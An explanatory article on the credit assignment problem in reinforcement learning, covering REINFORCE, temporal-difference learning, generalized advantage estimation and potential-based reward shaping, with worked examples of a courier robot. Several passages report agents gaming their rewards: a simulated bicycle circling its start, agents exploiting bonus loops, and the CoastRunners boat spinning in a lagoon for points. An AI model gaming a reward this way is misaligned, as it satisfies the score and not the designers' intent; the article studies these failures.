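# Reward shaping, step-level reward models and the credit assignment problem

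## The credit assignment problem and the first methods for delayed rewards, 1961 to 1992

The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each action, step or agent contributed to a result. It arises mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error and receives a numerical reward instead of correct answers. The problem is hard largely because the reward is delayed. A chess program may play forty moves before it receives a reward for winning, and a program that writes software may produce several hundred lines before they pass or fail a test. The result alone does not show which of those moves or lines mattered.

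A procedure that divides credit badly strengthens useless moves along with good ones, which slows or stalls learning. Researchers have tried to do better by predicting the result before it arrives, giving extra rewards along the way, splitting the task into smaller ones and training models to score single steps. Prediction is among the oldest of these ideas. Most of the mathematics behind the later methods comes from prediction and from the policy gradient, which adjusts a program's behaviour directly from the rewards it collects.

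### Minsky's statement of the problem

Later work still cites Marvin Minsky's formulation of the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field published in the *Proceedings of the IRE* in January 1961. Minsky observed that chess and checkers have a definite criterion of success, but that every win or loss follows from a vast number of internal decisions. The problem is to determine which of those decisions earned the win when the program wins.

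Minsky asked whether credit could be shared equally, so that each decision in a task with one million decisions would receive one-millionth of it. He thought this workable only in special machines whose parts act almost independently, and he judged such machines to be weak problem-solvers for that reason. Where decisions form hierarchies, he expected equal shares to need "fantastic" running times. He also quoted Allen Newell, who found it "extremely doubtful" that the words "win, lose or draw" carry enough information for a program to learn from whole games in any practical time. Three possible outcomes carry at most log₂3, or about 1.6, bits of information, however long the game lasts, which supports Newell's view.

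Minsky's main evidence was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 random instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran them, and recorded whether they succeeded at a small task such as computing the AND of two bits. After a success, it raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the practice of crediting individual instructions, when a working program depends on groups of instructions acting together. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because Friedberg's search also faced what Minsky called the "mesa phenomenon": most small changes to a program make no difference, and a few make an enormous one. Most changes therefore give a search that alters one instruction at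 a time no guidance, however well it divides the credit.

As remedies, he proposed defining success "in some rich local sense", so that a program could earn credit for reaching a subgoal, and making the training problems gradually harder. Much of the later research pursued these ideas.

Minsky's examples mix several questions that researchers now keep apart. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes temporal credit, which concerns the actions in a sequence, from structural credit, which concerns the individual parameters of a neural network, and from credit among several agents who share a reward. An undated University of Wisconsin page, *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where a program trains on correct answers. In supervised learning, feedback follows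 every action and shows the error of each output, so the temporal problem disappears. A delayed reward does neither. What follows is mainly about temporal credit, though credit among agents comes up again when several programs work on one task.

### Terms, and the courier task

A small example makes the terms precise. A courier robot has to open a locked door. It first takes a key or leaves it, each with probability 0.5. It then walks down the left or the right aisle, also with probability 0.5 each. Both aisles lead to the same door, so this choice doesn't affect the outcome. Finally, it tries the lock, which opens with probability 0.8 if the robot has the key and never opens otherwise. The robot receives a reward of 1 for opening the door and no other reward.

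A *state* is the situation in which the agent finds itself, described fully enough to determine the odds of what comes next: here, where the robot stands and whether it holds the key. An *action* is a choice open to it in that state. The *policy*, which researchers write π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. One complete attempt, with all its states, actions, observations and rewards, is a *trajectory*. The *return* from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, usually with a *discount* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

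Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A reward that arrives two steps later is multiplied by 0.81 when γ = 0.9. The courier task is short, so it uses γ = 1, and the return is 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise.

The *value* V(s) is the average return that the policy collects from state s onward. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in that state and follows its policy afterwards. Their difference is the *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. A *critic* is a learned model that predicts value, and training uses its predictions to assign credit to the policy's actions.

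The courier's advantages are easiest to compute backwards. Before the aisles and at the lock, a state has value 0.8 if the robot holds the key and 0 if it doesn't. At the start, taking the key therefore has action value 0.8 and skipping it has action value 0. The policy does each half the time, so the start has value 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. Taking the key has advantage 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, and skipping it has advantage 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. Either aisle has the same action value as the state in which the robot chooses it, 0.8 with the key and 0 without, so both aisles always have advantage 0 and the choice about the key gets all the credit and blame.

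Taking the key has an advantage of +0.4 even on attempts where the lock jams, because advantage averages over everything that could have followed. Advantage also depends on the policy. If the robot already took the key nine times in ten, the value of the start would be 0.72, and the advantage would be only +0.08 for taking the key and −0.72 for skipping it. Whether advantage is what people mean by credit is less settled than its wide use suggests. Pignatelli and colleagues find that the literature agrees on an informal notion of credit but has not clearly distinguished credit from other measures of an action's influence. In the courier example, at least, advantage gives the answer that most people would give.

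The courier's reward is *sparse*, meaning that it arrives rarely, in this case only at the end. A *dense* reward gives frequent feedback, such as a small bonus for picking up the key. Such bonuses can speed up learning, but they can also lead to reward hacking, where the agent earns high reward without achieving what the designer wanted.

### Crediting every action with the whole return

The most direct method gives every action in a trajectory the same credit, based on the final result. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) gave this method a theoretical basis with a family of algorithms called REINFORCE. The program runs its policy, waits for the result, and then makes the actions it took more likely if the result was good and less likely if it was bad.

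The justification takes only a few steps. Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network, and let J be the policy's expected return. J is the sum, over every possible trajectory, of that trajectory's probability P times its return G. Adjusting θ alters the probabilities and leaves the returns as they are. Since the derivative of P equals P times the derivative of log P, the gradient of J is itself an average over trajectories:

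∇J = E[ G · ∇log P ]

P is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities, such as the 0.8 of the lock. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so they drop out:

∇J = E[ G · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The program can estimate the right-hand side from its own attempts, without any model of the lock. Williams proved the corresponding result for his rule, which changes each weight by a learning rate times (r − b) times a sum of such derivative terms, one per time step. He called the derivative term the "characteristic eligibility" of the weight. On average, the change never points in a direction that lowers expected reward, and it points exactly along the gradient if all weights share the same learning rate.

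Despite its different notation, the rule resembles a learning operator that Minsky described in 1961, which moves the probability of the chosen response a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after a reward. Williams showed that one of the simplest algorithms in his family, a single unit choosing between two actions for a reward r of 0 or 1, changes its probability p by a constant times r(y − p), where y is 1 or 0 depending on the choice. The two rules are identical when the unit chooses y = 1 and is rewarded. Williams added a proof that covers whole networks and episodes of many steps.

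The number b in his rule is the *baseline*, a reference level that the program subtracts from the reward. It leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1 and their derivatives must therefore sum to 0. It can reduce the noise considerably. Suppose that the courier's chance of taking the key depends on a single weight w through the logistic function, and stands at 0.5. The derivative term is then +0.5 when the robot takes the key and −0.5 when it does not. Without a baseline, the only attempts that change w are those in which the door opens, which happens 40% of the time, and each contributes 1 × 0.5. The average is 0.2. With a baseline of 0.4, there are three cases:

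| Attempt | Probability | Return minus baseline | Contribution to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key taken, door opens | 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Key taken, lock jams | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Key skipped | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The average is again 0.2, the true gradient, but the variance falls from 0.06 to 0.02. The robot now also learns from its failures, because after an attempt without the key, the update raises the chance that it takes the key next time.

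Williams's theorem gave no guidance on which baseline to choose, but he reported that in experiments a running average of past rewards could greatly speed up convergence and sometimes changed the behaviour qualitatively. In one comparison he cited, from Sutton's 1984 doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, REINFORCE with such an average outperformed every other algorithm under study on small tasks with immediate reward. GRPO, a much later method for language models, still uses a baseline, scoring each attempt against other attempts at the same prompt.

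None of this removes the underlying weakness, which is that when an attempt succeeds by way of the left aisle, the update credits the left aisle exactly as much as the key. The errors cancel over many attempts, since just as many lucky successes go by way of the right aisle, but the number of attempts needed grows with the number of irrelevant choices. Williams described REINFORCE as generally very slow even when it succeeds, and the version for long episodes as especially slow, because it spreads credit or blame "uniformly over all past times". He also warned that a run can settle on an inferior action even though its updates point the right way on average, and that some of his tasks needed a carefully chosen reward function before the method found any solution.

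When rewards arrive along the way, crediting each action only with later rewards is a partial improvement that has no drawback, because no action can affect a reward that arrived before it. Williams mentioned this possibility without working out the details. It doesn't help the courier, whose only reward comes at the end.

### Learning from the next prediction

A different approach is to judge each step before the final result is known. Minsky had sketched a version of it in 1961 under the name "secondary reinforcement". A learning machine would contain an extra unit that recorded which signals tended to come before reward and issued rewards when those signals appeared. In principle, the machine could then reward itself for partial progress and work without a trainer. Minsky also warned that the values of such a system might "drift to a non-adaptive condition".

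Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program was already a working example. It scored board positions with a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. At each move, it compared a position's direct score with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, and used the sign of the difference to adjust the weights. The program could therefore learn at every move, without waiting for the game to end.

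Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, turned this practice into a general method and gave the first theory of it. Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects each prediction towards the next prediction instead of towards the final outcome. In his example, a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday, giving a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional method corrects Monday's forecast only after Saturday's weather is known, towards 100% if it rained or 0% if it didn't, whereas a TD method corrects it on Tuesday, towards 75%.

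With a learning rate of 0.1, the TD correction raises Monday's figure from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.525. The conventional correction changes it to 0.55 if it rains and 0.45 if it does not. If Tuesday's 75% is accurate, the conventional result averages 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525, the same as the TD result. However, the TD update can be made four days earlier and does not depend on whether it rains on Saturday.

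In the notation of states and rewards, the update has two lines:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

Here α is the learning rate and δₜ is the TD error, or residual, which measures how much better things turned out than the critic had predicted one step earlier. (Potential-based shaping, a method of the 1990s, adds a difference of similar form as an extra reward.) For a courier with an accurate critic, the residual on taking the key is 0 + 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. For either aisle it is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. At the lock it is +0.2 if the lock opens and −0.8 if it jams. The residuals for the key and the aisles equal their true advantages on every attempt, without averaging, because the lock's randomness affects only the lock's own residual.

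Sutton used a board game to show how learning from a later prediction can work better than learning from the final outcome. A player knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. One day a position he has never seen leads to this bad one, but he happens to win. If he learned only from outcomes, he would rate the new position as a winning one, because he won the only time he reached it. A TD method would rate it as bad because it led to a bad position, and this is very probably right. Sutton also described an exception. If the bad position always wins when it follows the new one, the TD method's rating is wrong, and learning from the final outcome would work better.

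In the courier example, suppose that the critic's input records where the robot stands but not whether it has the key. The critic's best prediction at the aisles and at the lock is then the overall average, 0.4. The prediction stays at 0.4 whether the robot takes the key or skips it, so the residual is 0 in both cases and the one decision that matters receives no credit. REINFORCE, though noisy, still gives taking the key an average of +0.4 and skipping it −0.4. A TD method carries information about the past only through its description of the present state, so an incomplete description can prevent credit from reaching earlier decisions.

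Sutton's experiments used a much simpler system, in which the state is fully observable. A walker starts in the middle of a row of five positions and steps left or right at random until it falls off one end. The task is to predict, from each position, the chance of leaving on the right, and the correct answers are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Sutton built 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared a conventional method, which learns from final outcomes, with a range of TD methods. When he presented each set repeatedly until the predictions stopped changing, the purest form of TD did best and the conventional method did worst, even though the conventional method minimizes error on the training data. Sutton explained that the conventional method fits chance features of the ten walks, while TD converges on the predictions that follow from the most likely model of the walk given those data,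 and these do better on future walks. For a class of linear predictors, he proved that TD converges on these predictions, and that it converges to the correct values as new data arrive.

The proofs cover prediction for a fixed source of data, but not a policy that changes while the critic is still learning, or a large neural network as the critic. Even so, Williams described combining an immediate-reward learner with a TD critic as a widely used approach to delayed reward, and cited designs by Barto, Sutton and Anderson from 1983 and by Sutton from 1984. In such designs, called actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy, and its updates use the critic's residual in place of the return.

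### Why news of a late reward travels slowly

All of this presumes a critic that is already accurate. At the start of training it is not, and one-step updates fill it in slowly from the far end. Suppose that the courier's critic begins with 0 everywhere and uses a learning rate of 0.5, and that the robot happens to take the key and open the door on three attempts in a row. The critic updates each state as the robot leaves it:

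| After success number | Value of the start | Value with key, before the aisles | Value with key, at the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first success, only the value of the state next to the reward changes, because each earlier state is updated from the value of the next state, which was still 0. The start's value first changes on the third success. Later failures will bring the estimates back towards their true values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. In a task of 100 steps, with a separate entry for each state, the start's value would not change until the hundredth successful pass along the same route.

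Sutton noticed the same effect in the random walk. When he presented each training set only once, the purest form of TD no longer performed best. He suggested, as one remedy, processing a finished sequence backwards, so that a single pass carries the reward from the last state to the first. But the learner must then store the sequence and wait for it to end, which loses one of TD's practical advantages.

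His other remedy works while the sequence is still running. An *eligibility trace* is a fading record of the states that the agent has recently visited. Each state's trace rises by 1 on a visit and then shrinks at every step by a factor λ between 0 and 1 (by γλ when there is a discount). When a residual appears, every state with a trace receives a share in proportion:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜeₜ(s)

With λ = 0.5, the courier's first success raises the value of the lock state to 0.5, the state before the aisles to 0.25 and the start to 0.125. With λ = 0, only the lock state's value changes, as in the first row of the table. With λ = 1, all three rise to 0.5. Sutton called the family TD(λ) and proved that, for linear predictors that change only at the end of each sequence, TD(1) makes exactly the same changes as conventional learning from the final outcome. The changes match because the gap between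 a prediction and the outcome equals the sum of all the changes in prediction between them. TD(1) can therefore compute the conventional result incrementally, and on long sequences it can do so with a small fraction of the memory that conventional learning needs.

In the single-presentation experiment, λ near 0.3 gave the lowest error and λ = 1 the highest. The best setting for a five-position walk is weak evidence about what works in longer tasks, because traces fade exponentially. At λ = 0.9, a decision made 100 steps before a reward keeps a trace of about 0.00003. At λ = 0.99 it keeps 0.37, but so does every irrelevant decision made at the same moment. A trace measures how recently something happened, which is at best a rough guide to whether it mattered. In the courier task, the aisle therefore gets more credit than the key.

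### Generalized advantage estimation

The form in which these ideas remain in everyday use came later. Schulman and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, applied the same fading weights to the credit that a critic passes to a policy. Their estimate of the advantage of the action at time t is a discounted sum of the residuals that follow it:

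Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

At λ = 0 only the first residual remains, and the policy update relies on the critic's estimate of the next state's value. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and leave Gₜ − V(sₜ), the full return minus a baseline, which is in effect REINFORCE with a critic. Intermediate values of λ blend the two.

λ controls a trade-off between variance, the scatter of the estimates from one attempt to the next, and bias, a consistent error that more attempts will not remove. The table illustrates both with the courier's credit for taking the key, when the critic is exact and when it is untrained and predicts 0 everywhere.

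| λ | Exact critic, door opens | Exact critic, lock jams | Untrained critic, door opens | Untrained critic, lock jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 1 | 0 |

With the exact critic, every row averages 0.4 over many attempts, since the door opens in 80% of them, and raising λ adds scatter without any benefit. With the untrained critic, the average credit for taking the key should exceed the average credit for skipping it by 0.8. The gap is 0 at λ = 0, 0.2 at λ = 0.5 and 0.8 at λ = 1. The better the critic, then, the lower λ should be. Real critics usually fall somewhere between these two and change during training, so practitioners tend to choose λ by experiment. A discount γ below 1 also reduces the noise from distant rewards, but if the aim is to maximize the undiscounted total, it undervalues long-delayed effects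 even when the critic is perfect.

Schulman and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in three dimensions, with control problems that were hard for their day. Neural networks learned running gaits for two-legged and four-legged robots, and learned to make the two-legged robot stand up from lying on the ground. The tasks with the two-legged robot took simulated experience equal to one or two weeks of real time. The training also used a trust-region procedure, which limits how far each update can move the policy and the critic, so the results are evidence for the combination more than for the advantage estimate alone.

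Every method from REINFORCE onward needs occasional successes to learn from. The courier opens its door on 40% of attempts, which is a high rate. If it had to make ten correct choices instead of one, each at even odds, and then face the same lock, it would open the door about once in 1,280 attempts. Until the first success, every return is 0, and a critic that started at 0 produces residuals of 0 at any setting of λ. The robot is then on Minsky's flat ground, and methods that divide credit can't help it cross because it hasn't earned any yet.

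## Extra rewards along the way: shaping and the potential-based theorem, from the 1990s

When a program rarely reaches its goal, a designer can help by rewarding it for getting closer. Researchers call this *shaping*, a term from experimental psychology. B. F. Skinner trained rats to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it, because a rat rewarded only for pushing the lever might take a long time to find it. In reinforcement learning, the designer adds a shaping reward F to the task's own reward R. The program trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it by R alone.

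### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then steer it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The rider learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and lost none while moving away.

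Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right gives 2 and a step left gives −1. Stepping right and then back gives a net reward of 1, and without discounting the agent can collect more than 100 by repeating these two steps.

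The courier can fail in the same way if it is able to put the key back after taking it, which returns it to the start. With the discount now set to γ = 0.9, taking the key and going straight to the door is worth 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648, because the courier tries the lock two steps after it takes the key. The designer now adds a flat bonus of 0.5 for every pick-up. The direct trip is then worth 1.148, but repeatedly taking the key and putting it back forever is worth 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63, so the best policy for R + F never tries the lock.

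### Paying for the change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot make such loops profitable. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the learner for the discounted change in potential between one state and the next, s':

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Suppose the courier's potential is 0.5 in every state where it holds the key and 0 everywhere else, including at the end of the attempt.

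| Step | Flat bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | +0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = +0.45 |
| Put the key back | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Walk down an aisle with the key | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 |
| Try the lock with the key | 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Any step without the key | 0 | 0 |

Taking the key and putting it back now earns a total of 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0. The shaping rewards on the direct trip also add up to 0, since 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.81 × 0.5 = 0. The direct trip is therefore still worth 0.648, while the endless loop is worth 0.

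The general proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trajectory of T steps:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way enters with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure, with the same discount both times, so only the two ends remain. If the task goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to 0. Shaping then adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every policy, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Starting the sum from any later state gives two further identities, which hold for every policy:

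Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Subtracting one from the other shows that each action's advantage is the same with and without shaping. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, as Klassen points out.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary when the designer has no further knowledge of the task. Any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may then make a suboptimal policy look best. This is because a bonus without the potential form adds up to different totals on some pair of equally long routes between the same two states. One can construct a task in which the route with the smaller bonus is slightly better without the bonuses, so that adding them reverses the choice. A designer who knows the environment well may still use other bonuses safely. For example, the flat bonus for the key is harmless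 in the original courier task, where the robot cannot put the key back, and becomes harmful only when it can.

Attempts that end need one more condition, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes. Suppose Φ is 1 when the robot holds the key, and the robot may also end the attempt by carrying the key home. If the state "at home with the key" keeps its potential of 1, going home earns 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 in shaping rewards. Trying the lock, which ends at potential 0, is still worth 0.648, so the robot would learn to go home instead. Setting the potential of every final state to 0 removes the problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that this requirement applies even when the program cuts an attempt short after a fixed number of steps. When a program learns its potential from data, the designer has to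 impose the condition explicitly.

### What shaping does to a learner

If the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every policy, their benefit must come from their timing. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that use Q-learning, a temporal-difference method that keeps a table of action values and updates each entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards, and the other starts with Q₀ + Φ and receives none. He showed that both make the same updates given the same experiences, so shaping has the same effect on learning as adding Φ to the initial values.

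The courier's first pick-up illustrates why. The shaped learner starts with a table of zeros, so its error is the shaping reward, 0.45. The other learner receives no reward but starts with a value of 0.5 for the next state, so its error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Wiewiora's proof extends this by induction. If the past changes to both tables match, Φ contributes the same amount to both errors, so the next change matches too. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. As a result, the two learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, as nearly all learners do. Wiewiora concluded that in a task with a table of values, one should simply use the potential as the table's initial values.

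Potential-based shaping thus gives the agent a first guess about value, which it gradually replaces as it gains experience. The best guess is the value of the best policy, V*. For the courier, V* is 0.648 at the start, 0.72 with the key before the aisles, 0.8 with the key at the lock and 0 once the robot has left without the key. With Φ = V*, taking the key earns 0.9 × 0.72 − 0.648 = 0, and skipping it earns −0.648. Every correct action earns 0 on average, and every mistake earns a negative reward on the step where the robot makes it.

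In a policy gradient that uses full returns, the potential instead acts as a baseline like the one in REINFORCE. The shaped return from time t is Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), the ordinary return minus a number that depends only on the current state, so shaping can reduce the noise in the updates but doesn't change their average. In the undiscounted courier task, setting Φ(start) = 0.4 produces the same update for the key as the earlier baseline of 0.4.

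It follows that shaping cannot guide such a learner to its first success. If every return so far is 0, the shaped returns are −Φ(sₜ), and the updates they produce average to nothing. A learner that relies on a critic does get guidance. On an attempt where the lock jams, with a critic that still predicts 0 everywhere, generalized advantage estimation at λ = 0 gives taking the key a credit of +0.45, and at λ = 1 it gives 0. GRPO removes even the baseline effect if it compares only the total returns of attempts at one prompt, since all of them start in the same state and contain the same −Φ(s₀). (Whether the step scores of a process reward model have the potential form at all became a question for later work on language models.)

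### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem concerns which policy is best, but a finite training run may end far from that policy. Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this with the ideal potential, Φ = V*, on a task where an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from the top left to the bottom right. When every entry in the agent's table started at 1 or at −1, learning did not converge within 100,000 steps. When the entries started at 0, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to become stable. Starting them 0.01 away from 0 removed the instability.

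The starting values matter because the agent compares each shaped reward with what it already expects. If it starts at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, and the agent has to try all of them, often several times, to find the best one. If it starts at −1, a mistake with a penalty smaller than 1 still seems better than the untried actions, so the agent repeats whichever action it happened to try first.

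Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential of every non-final state, chosen to cancel the mismatch between rewards and starting values. In theory this does not change the ranking of policies, but it improved learning in their experiments, which included neural networks. Because final states must keep a potential of 0, the constant also acts as a bonus or penalty for ending the attempt in any way. The agent may therefore rush towards every ending or avoid them all, including the goal.

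Discounting can also give a negative reward to a step that makes progress. In the courier's table, carrying the key down an aisle is progress but earns −0.05. When potentials are positive, a step earns a positive reward only if its gain in potential exceeds (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. For a potential of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the gain must exceed about 0.056. Müller and Kudenko show that potentials which vary continuously always produce some rewards with the wrong sign, though these cancel over a whole trajectory.

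A poor potential can also slow learning. Wiewiora cited earlier results showing that, in tasks with a single goal, an agent whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once. Starting values that are too high keep this time polynomial in a deterministic environment. Since a potential has the same effect as starting values, one that is too low carries the same risk.

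There is less theory on when shaping helps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a 2003 result by Laud and DeJong about the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than the whole task. In the courier example, shaping cuts the key's horizon from three decisions to one. The original tests, by Ng and colleagues, were small. They used grids in which each move succeeded 80% of the time, and estimated a state's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. Shaping with this estimate, or with half of it, made learning faster.

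### Advice about actions, and an error in a proof

An expert often knows which action is good without knowing what a state is worth. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)

The learned values then satisfy Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), and the subtracted term can now differ between actions in the same state. Suppose an expert advises the courier to take the key by setting Φ(start, take) = 0.7, with all other potentials at 0. After learning, the shaped value of taking the key is 0.648 − 0.7 = −0.052, and that of skipping it is 0. If the courier picks the action with the higher shaped value, it leaves the key behind, even though the expert advised taking it and taking it has the higher original value. The courier has to add Φ(s,a) back before it compares actions.

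Good potentials remained awkward to write, so in 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed having a program find them, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. An expert writes any bonus, such as a point for every move to the right. A second learner then learns action values using the negative of this bonus as its reward. These values serve as the potential, which changes as the second learner improves. Once the values settle, the shaping reward equals the expert's bonus on average.

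The method drew on a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko, which allows state-based potentials to change during learning, provided that each shaping reward uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested their method on a 20 by 20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, towards the goal. An agent given this bonus directly got worse over 100 episodes as it found a loop, much like the agent in the bicycle example. When the method converted the bonus first, the agent learned considerably faster than it did with no bonus.

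Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found a mistake in this proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). Harutyunyan and colleagues had argued that the agent only needs to add back the potential's initial value, Φ₀, so no correction is needed if the potential starts at 0. This is right only for the first action the agent ever takes. At a later time t, the agent's values are missing the current potential, Φₜ(s,a), which differs between actions.

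The earlier experiments had used only good advice, so they could not reveal the error. Behboudian and colleagues built a four-square grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The converted advice kept the agent from the best policy, even with more exploration. When they corrected the method by adding Φₜ back, the agent found the best policy, but it now learned more slowly with good advice than with none. Helpful advice pushes the potential steadily down, so the latest value is lower than the values that shaped earlier rewards. Adding it back therefore discourages the actions that the expert recommended.

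Their own method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns the ordinary values, adds a term for the advice only when it chooses an action, and reduces this term to 0 during training. Good advice sped up learning on the larger grid and a pole-balancing task. In the four-square grid, bad advice did not prevent the agent from finding the best policy. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned how fast the advice faded to suit the quality of the advice. In the four-square grid, the best setting removed bad advice within 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone who does not know whether the advice is good would have to guess how fast to remove it.

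Bahrpeyma describes another problem with potentials that change. Many programs store past steps and learn from them again later. Suppose the potential for holding the key was 0.5 when the courier stored its steps and has since risen to 0.8. If the program updates only the arrival terms, taking the key now earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while putting it back still subtracts the recorded 0.5. The loop again gives a net reward, 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. Recomputing both terms with the current potential avoids this, but the learning target then moves whenever the potential changes, and the theorems do not cover how well the program learns from a moving target.

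### Bonuses for exploration

The same concern applies to *intrinsic motivation*, which gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and requires no knowledge of the task. The bonus can help the agent find its first reward, but the agent can also end up mainly pursuing the bonus. In the "noisy TV problem", an agent stays with a source of random novelty instead of seeking the task's reward.

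*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to make these bonuses safe. One method from 2024, potential-based intrinsic motivation, pays the bonuses as usual and subtracts all of them at the last step. A generalization from the same year can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. Both worked in small grid worlds. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely earns points by chance, neither these two methods nor PIES outperformed an agent trained with the raw bonus.

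The size of the later deductions may be one reason. To cancel a bonus in discounted terms, a deduction must be larger by a factor of 1/γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 requires a deduction of about 23,000.

Forbes and colleagues proposed a different repair without repayment, called ADOPS. The agent keeps separate critics for the task's reward and for the bonus. At each step, the program checks whether the bonus would change which actions look best, and adjusts the bonus only if so. On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS beat the raw bonus. The total bonus under ADOPS can depend on what the agent does, so the method allows safe rewards that no potential of the earlier kind can express. This is consistent with the 1999 theorem, because the critics supply knowledge of the particular task. However, the guarantee of safety assumes that the critics' value estimates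 are correct, which is unlikely when the agent has hardly ever seen a reward.

### Dense rewards without the protection

Many dense rewards have no such safeguard. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never completed the course, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average. The points were the task's only reward, R, and they ranked policies wrongly. Adding a potential-based reward could not have helped, because such shaping preserves that ranking.

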